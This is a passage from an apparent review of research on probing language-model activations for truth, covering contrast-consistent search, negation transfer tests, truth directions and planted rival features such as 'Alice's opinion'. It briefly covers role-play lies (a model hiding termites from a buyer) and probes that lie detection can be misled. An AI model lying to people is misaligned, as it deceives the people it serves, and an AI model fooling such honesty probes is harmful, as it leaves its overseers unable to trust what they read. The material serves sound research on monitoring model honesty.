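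Many other sets of answers would also be consistent. If $n$ statements are logically independent, each can be true or false whatever the others are, which gives $2^n$ combinations. Once the truth values of these statements are fixed, logic determines the value of every statement built from them. With three statements there are eight combinations. In the table, A is "grass is green", B is "the earth is flat" and C is "Tripoli is in Libya".

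| A | B | C | A and B | B or C | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alice |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Someone wrong about all three |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

None of the eight rows contains a contradiction. Full consistency excludes the property "is false", which breaks the rule for "and" because it can apply to "A and B" without applying to A. But it doesn't exclude the property "is believed by a person who is wrong about A, B and C and reasons correctly from there". If the probe outputs probabilities instead of plain answers, any weighted average of the eight rows also obeys the rules.

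Logical connections between statements reduce the number of consistent ways to label them true or false. "All mammals are warm-blooded", "cats are mammals" and "cats are warm-blooded" can be labeled consistently in seven ways instead of eight, because the third can't be false if the other two are true. Mathematics is a special case, since the rules of arithmetic alone rule out "22 + 59 = 237". For ordinary facts about the world, Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that checking all the axioms of probability would "not come close to isolating truth".

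Stricter rules might also make a probe miss what the model really believes. In a discussion post about their theorems, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that a capable model's beliefs would obey the laws of probability at all, because keeping probabilities even approximately consistent takes an enormous amount of computation. Besides, logical coherence is only one of several things that a belief requires.

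### From existing probes to trained ones

Both theorems are about which probes exist. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't prove that a linear probe can express every set of answers or that training would find the wrong one.

To follow a property $h$, a probe must give opposite outputs to the two texts in each pair. A linear probe can do this only if the activations carry a signal that combines $h$ with the final word of the text. For truth, this signal is whether the final word is the right answer, and for Alice's opinions, it is whether the final word agrees with Alice. Both signals could plausibly be useful to a model, but it is harder to see why a model would combine the final word with the number of letters in the question.

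Yet models seem to represent many combinations of features that have no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post, reports that linear probes could read such combinations from LLaMA-2-13B. Participants in the post's discussion expected most of these combinations to be much less prominent than basic features, which would make them harder for an unsupervised probe to find. One participant noted that "true according to Alice" is different, because keeping track of what Alice thinks is useful to a model.

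Linearity offers less protection when the training set is small. Suppose there are 600 contrast pairs, which give 1,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each. The probe then has more than three weights for every activation. Unless the activations are arranged in an unusual way, the probe can give any set of answers to the training questions with almost no loss, except "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, which normalisation blocks. But a probe that had memorised arbitrary answers would probably fail on new questions. CCS probes often transfer well between datasets, so training must usually find something more systematic.

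Schouten and Bloem studied what CCS finds by training probes on Llama 2 7B with each of its two losses alone. They chose datasets on which CCS works well. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 30 random starting points.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
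| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency loss, which is supposed to identify truth, did little by itself. A probe can satisfy it with a direction along which the activations hardly vary, because every output is then close to 0.5. The confidence loss penalises such directions and favours those with a lot of variation. Contrast pairs often make truth one of the features that vary a lot, which Schouten and Bloem give as one reason CCS works. As a better measure, they propose a direction's inconsistency relative to how much the activations vary along it.

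The same method was less reliable on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between runs that used the same data and loss but different starting points. The starting point changed which answers the probe learned. Farquhar and colleagues also cite work by Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

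Methods other than CCS also depend on how prominent a property is. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested its own method, which searches for a consistent set of labels, on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This preference is consistent, but nothing makes it prominent to a model judging the quality of poems, and the method did no better than guessing. Conversely, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that prominent features other than truth misled every prompting and probing method it studied.

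Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems to an older result about unsupervised learning. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unsupervised methods can't separate the underlying factors in data, such as an object's size and its colour, without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two independent factors follow bell curves of equal width, rotating the axes gives two new independent factors with the same bell curves, so it is impossible to tell from the data which axes are the original ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to probes, but for them too, when many solutions fit equally well, the choice between them depends on assumptions. Locatello and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions openly. For CCS, the main one is that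 truth is more prominent than the other properties that fit equally well.

### Listing the truth-like features

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argues that a model's beliefs could be found even if the loss doesn't single out truth. He expects a model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, perhaps two to eight. A researcher could search for one, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on until none are left. The researcher would then have to work out which feature represents the model's own belief. Burns suggests using questions that a very capable model can answer but people can't. On these questions, a probe for "what a person would say" should give probabilities near 50%, while a probe for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

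The plan depends on the list being short. Burns argues that tracking what Bill Gates in particular would think of a statement is of little use to a model unless the text mentions him. An early critique, *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, objects that many belief systems besides the model's own are "truth-like". Farquhar and colleagues agree, and expect models to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Some of these features might appear only with certain prompts, so a search could miss them.

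Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) showed that a model can represent someone else's beliefs separately from the facts. They gave Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The statement is about what the pitcher contains. They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some heads carried information about both.

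The model also seems to use this information. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction that one of their probes had found, the model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about characters with false beliefs, but fell from 95% to 85% on questions about characters with true beliefs.

Noor's belief is a feature that CCS can't distinguish from truth, because she believes exactly one of "the pitcher contains oat milk" and its negation. Sturgeon and colleagues probed for another such feature, what people of a past era believed. But these studies show only that a model can represent a few viewpoints, in text that introduces a character or on claims that the researchers chose, not that it represents thousands at once. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they have no solid evidence against the list of such features being short.

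Even with a short list of candidates, we would still have to pick out the model's own beliefs. Burns's test distinguishes them from the beliefs of people who know less than the model. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a very capable model could also represent other very capable agents, including one that is almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question. That agent would answer just as confidently. They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from what they represent about others, but they tried and failed to devise a method that uses such a difference to tell the two apart.

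They also tried to show that CCS can find other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They suspect several causes, including a bug in their code and the limits of Chinchilla, the 2022 model they used for most of these tests. They were less confident in their hypothesis than before the experiment, but most of them still put the chance that it is right at 90% to 95%, and one put it at 75%.

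## Tests on new kinds of sentence

The two formal arguments show which properties a probe could have learned. To find out which one it learned, researchers run it on sentences chosen to differ from its training data, such as negations or sums. They call this a transfer test.

A probe's failure on a new kind of sentence can be stronger evidence than its success. Suppose a probe does well on sentences like "Paris is in France" and badly on sentences like "Paris is not in Japan". If the model can tell that the second kind of sentence is true, the probe doesn't track truth. Doing well on both kinds would only rule out features that differ from truth on the new sentences. The probe couldn't be tracking "true and contains no negation", but it could still be tracking "commonly believed", since most people also believe that Paris is not in Japan.

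When a probe fails on new sentences, an accuracy far below 50% is more informative than one near 50%. An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the model doesn't know the answers, or that the new sentences need a different cutoff. If accuracy is far below 50%, the probe must have found a feature that correlates positively with truth on the training sentences and negatively on the new ones.

### Negation

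Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both early methods on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 60 layers. For the supervised method, they trained Azaria and Mitchell's network on every subject except one, then tested it on sentences about that subject and on negated versions of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences are true. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the probes labelled correctly.

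| Test sentences | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

Without extra training, the probes do worse than guessing in five of the six results on negations. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negation the same score as the original sentence, so an accuracy of 82% would become about 18%. The results for negated facts are between 18% and 50%, so the word "not" seems to have changed the probes' outputs, but much too little.

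The extra training added negated sentences from the other subject and the positive versions of the test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann were surprised that this helped so little. The positive versions may even have done some harm, because a flexible network can memorise that "the earth orbits the sun" is true and then give the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not".

For CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann paired each sentence with its negation. They tried several set-ups, and accuracy was always between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The loss was nevertheless very low. It fell to 0.003 at layer 56, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

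The probes at layers 56 and 60 had learned to detect negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations to hide the negation. About half of the sentences with a negation were true, as were about half of those without one, so a probe for truth would have averaged around 0.5 on both groups. At layer 60, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. At layer 56, the averages were 0.990 and 0.012. At layer 52, they were 0.389 and 0.601 and the accuracy was 50.2%, so that probe reached its low loss through some other feature unrelated to truth.

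### Training on statements and their opposites

Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negations in the training data would give better probes. Marks and Tegmark tested the idea on LLaMA-2 models with simpler sentences written from templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They tried to keep the wording from giving away which statements were true. For example, they chose the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

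Adding the opposite of each training statement raised the probes' average accuracy on other datasets. For probes trained on statements about cities, most of the gain came on negated Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), so training with "not" carried over to a new subject. For comparisons of numbers, the opposites replaced "larger than" with "smaller than". Training on both also helped on sentences with a quite different structure, even though neither phrase contains a negation. On the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, logistic regression, difference-of-means and CCS probes trained on both kinds of comparison all labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

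Marks and Tegmark also tested whether truth probes might only be detecting how probable the text is. For plain statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. For negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because false endings tend to be more probable. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. They trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. These probes could tell true from false in plain Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false. The activations therefore carry information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

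Probes can also fail transfer tests that don't involve negation. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe correctly labelled 82% of new answers from TruthfulQA but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets. Asking the model directly gave 63% on those eight. Training on about 40 other datasets raised the probe's accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the amount of data, and about ten examples from each were enough for good results.

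### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark had shown that opposites help, but not why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation. They approximate the activation $a$ of a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's topic. The number $\tau$ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and $p$ is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it contains a negation. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. Along the polarity direction, $t_P$, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but false negated statements lie further than true ones.

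As a two-dimensional example, let $\mu = (0, 0)$, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, b)$. "Paris is in France" then lies at $(1, b)$ and "Paris is in Japan" at $(-1, -b)$. A difference-of-means probe trained on these two sentences points in the direction $(1, b)$. It gives a sentence at $(x, y)$ the score $x + by$, and a positive score means "true".

| Sentence | Position | Score if $b = 2$ | Score if $b = 1$ | Score if $b = 0.5$ |
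|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | $(1, b)$ | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | $(-1, -b)$ | −5 | −2 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | $(1, -b)$ | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Paris is not in France | $(-1, b)$ | 3 | 0 | −0.75 |

The probe is right about the affirmative sentences in every column. On the negated ones, it is wrong if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, useless if they are equally long, and right if $t_P$ is shorter. The rule doesn't depend on the two directions being perpendicular, because the score of a true negated sentence is always

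$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

The example also shows why training on opposites helps. If the training data contains all four sentences, the true ones average $(1, 0)$ and the false ones $(-1, 0)$. The difference between these averages lies entirely along $t_G$, because the contributions of $t_P$ cancel.

Bürger and colleagues found both directions in LLaMA3-8B, and the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. A classifier that used only $t_P$ was highly accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. They then built a supervised probe around $t_G$ that adjusts for negation and sentence length, and compared it with two older methods. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers.

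| Test | Probe built on $t_G$ | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, plain and negated | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

All three methods had negated statements in their training data and coped with negations on new topics. In the role-play test, the model played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Bürger and colleagues used 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies, so a few cases noticeably change the accuracy. In the published version of their paper, they report 94% accuracy on such lies.

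They also removed both directions from the activations of statements about cities and trained a new probe on what was left, and it could still separate true statements from false ones. They infer that the activations also contain features specific to one topic that correlate with truth within that topic. A probe trained on a single topic could rely on those features instead of $t_G$.

### Early and late layers

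Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, the 12th of 32. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements. On the negations of such statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers ranked negated statements well, even though they had never been trained on any.

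The lengths of the two directions account for this change. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%, which matches the column of the example where $b$ is greater than 1. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, which was shrinking. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, using plain and negated statements about cities. The direction separating true from false plain statements and the direction doing so for negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

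Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than truth directions in general. Early layers may represent something like "Paris and France go together", which matches truth only in sentences without "not". A researcher who tested a probe on an early layer using only affirmative statements would see near-perfect accuracy and miss the problem.

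The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, though, because they were trained on the last layers of the model. Other differences could matter: the probes were more flexible than linear ones, the sentences were less uniform, and the probes used the activation of the last word instead of the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by the word itself, such as "China", whether or not the statement was true.

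### Harder sentences, instructions and context

The probes of Poulis and colleagues failed on tasks that require intermediate results, even in the later layers. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on such sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on those lists but reached only 0.57 on the lists of five. The difficulty began with lists of three. A list of two doesn't require counting when the stated number is two, since the model can check that both cities are in the country.

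Tests on arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", were much less accurate on expressions with two operations and even less accurate on those with three. Probes trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

These failures are harder to interpret than the reversal on negations. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could answer the questions, and if a model hasn't computed a sum, it has no belief about the answer for a probe to detect. The AUROC of 0.82 on lists of five shows that the activations contain some relevant information that the probe trained on lists of two didn't detect. But the more successful probe may have found a feature specific to that task, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so sentence length changed along with difficulty.

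The wording around a statement also affects probes. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for bare statements with probes for the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers, and a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy at certain layers when the added text was present. But the added text sometimes improved transfer between subjects. It raised the average AUROC on simple facts from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation sums, and from a weak score to 0.96 for probes trained on two-operation sums. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but deleted "Answer", the direction was again close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone did not cause the change.

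In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied what happens when a relevant text, such as a fact-check, comes with the statement. They told four models either to support or to refute each statement, and subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true one. They did this with and without the text, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but never to zero. In later layers, it stayed level for most datasets, but rose again in three of the four models when the text contradicted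 what the model had learned in training. Such texts also produced larger angles than texts that agreed with what the model had learned.

The result suggests that a probe fitted to bare statements may misread statements that come with evidence. But the angle is weak evidence about truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for one statement would reverse both of its differences and leave the angle between them unchanged, so Adarsh and colleagues would have measured the same angles with random labels. The angles could therefore reflect how the models represent the instruction to support or refute, which changes with the context for reasons unrelated to truth.

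### How much the wording explains

A probe might pass a transfer test because both datasets contain the same clues in their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked this for Marks and Tegmark's results by training ordinary classifiers on the words and short strings of letters in each statement, without a language model. Their accuracy is a baseline that a probe has to beat before its success is evidence about the model's activations.

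The wording-only classifiers were close to chance within most of the datasets, but they reached 97% to 99% on the comparisons of numbers. When both numbers lie between 51 and 99, a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can succeed by learning which words tend to come first in true statements. High probe accuracy on these comparisons therefore shows very little. The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of wording-only classifiers and Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on two LLaMA-2 models when transferred between datasets.

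| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the top two rows, the classifiers gained nothing on the new sentences from what they had learned about wording, while the probes were almost perfect. Garg calculates how much of the possible improvement over the baseline a probe achieves. For the Spanish translations, that is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. This is the best evidence from these tests that the probes read something the model has learned about the world, since a list of number comparisons contains no information about what a Spanish word means.

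The bottom two rows show the opposite pattern. The words that indicate a true "larger than" statement indicate a false "smaller than" statement, so the wording-only classifier got every answer wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% right. It may have picked up the same clues or a feature of the model that reverses in the same way, and we can't tell which from the score. Using a larger model didn't always help. On negated cities, the probe scored 75% on the smaller model and 37% on the larger one.

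Garg's baseline rules out only the rival properties that a classifier can learn from the training sentences' wording. It doesn't rule out "commonly believed", because knowing what people believe about Spanish words takes the same kind of knowledge as knowing what the words mean. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements for their main datasets so that the models would know the answers. They acknowledge that their tests therefore cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

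## Rival features planted in front of unsupervised probes

Researchers can make a rival feature independent of the right answer by adding it to the text themselves and choosing at random which version each question gets. The added feature then agrees with the right answer on only about half of the questions. A probe that tracks the right answer will therefore agree with the added feature about half the time, and a probe that tracks the added feature will be right about half the time.

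Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind to test whether the rival probes in their theorems appear in practice. They used three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it further trained to follow instructions; and the much larger Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and sort short texts by topic.

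On each set of contrast pairs, they trained CCS, the top principal component and k-means clustering, with 50 random seeds per method. They reported all 50 runs, which shows how much the outcome depends on the seed, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the best CCS run.

### Banana and Shed

In the ordinary film task, each text contains a review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". The modified version adds the same word to the end of both texts in a pair, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

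On Chinchilla, CCS, k-means and the top principal component all classified the sentiment of reviews well without the extra words "Banana" and "Shed". Adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to about 50%. K-means and the top principal component now separated "Banana" from "Shed". The CCS runs fell into two groups, and in a substantial number of runs the probe predicted the extra word perfectly. Sentiment was still detectable in the activations, but it was less prominent than the extra word.

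The unsupervised methods did not always pick up the planted words. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, the top principal component and k-means still predicted the right answer well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the planted word. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were generally less affected, though some CCS probes still learned the planted word. These exceptions fit Farquhar and colleagues' explanation that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

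### How CCS can learn a word that both texts share

The probe learns a combination of the extra word and the label word, as Rohin Shah, a member of the team, explained in the comments on *Discussion* (2023), the team's online post about the paper. A probe for the extra word alone would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end with "Banana" or both end with "Shed", so it would give them the same score.

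Let $l$ be 1 if a text says "positive" and −1 if it says "negative". Let $w$ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let $s$ be 1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the activations carry the four signals in the table and the reviews are balanced, so that $w$ and $s$ average zero.

| Signal | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | After normalisation | Low CCS loss possible? |
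|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label word, $l$ | 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | No |
| Extra word, $w$ | $w$ | $w$ | $w$ and $w$ | No |
| Extra word combined with label, $wl$ | $w$ | $-w$ | $w$ and $-w$ | Yes |
| Label is correct, $sl$ | $s$ | $-s$ | $s$ and $-s$ | Yes |

Normalisation removes the label word but leaves its combination with the extra word, $wl$. The signal that CCS is supposed to find, $sl$, is the same kind of combination, so Shah doubted that more normalisation could remove $wl$ without also removing $sl$.

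Sam Marks thought it absurd that a model would compute something as useless as $wl$. The experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* were meant to refute the idea, but they supported Shah.

### Alice's stated opinion

Real film reviews don't end with "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural rival, the opinion of a character. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews and adds that people "always copy her answers". It then gives the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ends with "I think it is" and a label.

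The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time, the CCS runs did not split into two groups. The pattern was similar for most combinations of model and dataset, and at every layer of Chinchilla tested. One sentence giving Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took about five, such as "She says it's clearly positive", to produce a clear effect in T5-FLAN-XXL.

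Farquhar and colleagues warn that these probes may have found something much simpler than Alice's belief. In this prompt, the label matches Alice's opinion exactly when the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears in both, so a probe that only detected whether the two words were the same would get identical scores. The experiment is strong evidence that unsupervised probes can miss the right answer, but weak evidence that they pick up a character's beliefs.

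### Alice's unstated opinion

The third experiment removes the word that the probe could match. The prompt gives three solved examples in which Alice picks the topic of a text, followed by a new text and her answer. She is always right in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she answers wrongly whenever the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts are about companies, and Alice has not yet given an opinion on any of them.

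Farquhar and colleagues used only the other texts to decide which of a probe's two groups meant "correct". A probe that tracked Alice's opinion could therefore score far below 50% on companies instead of having its groups swapped. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. The rest matched the right answers. All the probes had the same activations, loss and training procedure, and differed only in their starting weights. The top principal component and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies, although Alice's opinion was also prominent in a plot of the activations.

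It is debatable whether the probes that followed Alice were wrong. Both texts in each pair have the form "Alice says" followed by a choice, and in the modified version Alice would in fact say the wrong one. But about half of the probes would have misled someone who wanted to know the topic of the text, and the training criterion would not have revealed this.

The result also seems to depend on the model. The CCS probes on T5-11B mostly learned whether a text was about a company, under either prompt, while those on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect on three other models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion on company texts, and the top principal component was right every time. But when they asked Mistral directly, the prompt lowered its accuracy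 on company texts from 96% to 39%. In this case, the unsupervised probes worked as their inventors had hoped, recovering the right answer while the model's output matched Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues think that Mistral is too small to represent Alice's unstated opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does.

### Changing only the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts with no planted feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true. One version of the prompt added instructions to read each question literally and to avoid "falling prey to any common myths". Another attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions. On Chinchilla, both versions raised accuracy, especially for the top principal component and k-means. Mentioning the professor added little to the effect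 of the instructions.

A researcher without labels could not tell which prompt worked best. But TruthfulQA may not be a good test. Laurito and colleagues found many ambiguous questions in it, and their results on it varied too much to support any conclusion. They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

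| Method | Plain question | With instructions | With instructions and professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the right answers were about equally decodable in each case. The instructions probably made those answers more prominent, which matters only for a probe trained without labels.

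In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) checked whether CCS responds to a word's meaning or just its presence. They trained CCS on 16 models using pairs of harmful and safe statements, many of which differed only by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

Sadiekh and colleagues used a contradiction index to measure how far a probe accepts or rejects both statements of a pair. The index is near 0 when the probe clearly separates the two. On the larger models, it differed by 0.073 on average between two ways of phrasing the pairs, but by 0.322 between the data with "not" and the data without it. The probes therefore responded to what "not" means. This doesn't show that they detect truth, because the safe statement in these pairs is also the polite and socially approved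 one, and the study planted no feature that would separate these properties.

### Why CCS and principal components agree

CCS and the top principal component often made the same mistakes in these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same answer and compared that with what chance predicts. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share

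$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the questions. Two methods that are each 80% accurate should agree on 68%, for example. CCS and the principal component agreed more often than this in every case.

Some extra agreement is to be expected from any two methods that read the same activations, since both will tend to fail on questions that the model finds hard. But there is also a mathematical reason, which Scott Emmons set out, with credit to Nora Belrose, in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (2023). Choose a direction, and let $a$ and $b$ now be the positions along it of the "Yes" text and the "No" text of a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

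$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab],$$

where $E$ means the average over all pairs. The top principal component is the direction that makes this variance largest. The first two terms are large if the texts lie far from zero, which resembles CCS's demand for confidence. The last term is positive if the two texts tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency.

The table gives this calculation for three directions. For each direction, half of the pairs have the positions shown, and the other half have those positions with the signs reversed.

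| Direction | $a$ | $b$ | $E[a^2]+E[b^2]$ | $-2E[ab]$ | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opposite sides | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B: same side | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| C: only one text varies | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Principal components thus favour consistent directions like A over inconsistent ones like B, even though the method has no explicit consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues overstate the case when they say the method ignores consistency entirely.

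Emmons, too, concludes that CCS's performance comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs, because the simpler methods perform nearly as well. Even the small remaining gap may come from CCS's ability to adjust its cutoff, since the simpler methods always use zero. Emmons suggested testing this by comparing AUROCs, which don't depend on a cutoff.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair that builds on the normalisation in CCS. It has four steps:

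1. Record the activations of both texts in each contrast pair and average them.
2. Group the averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Train CCS or find the top principal component as usual.

The "Banana" example shows why this can work. Averaging the two texts of a pair cancels $wl$ and $sl$, which have opposite signs in the two texts, but keeps $w$, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, $wl$ is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting each group's average removes it. The correct label, $sl$, varies within each group, so it remains.

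Laurito and colleagues tested the method on six models. The table gives Mistral-7B's average accuracy on the right answers, in percent, with the ordinary normalisation and with theirs.

| Planted feature | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clusters | Principal component, ordinary | Principal component, clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

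The gains were large, except for the principal component when Alice gives her opinion. Results on the other models were broadly similar, though the gains were smaller in the experiment with Alice's opinion, where the method made the probes on Phi-2 worse. On CommonClaim, where there was no planted feature to remove, the method did not change the effect of the instructions.

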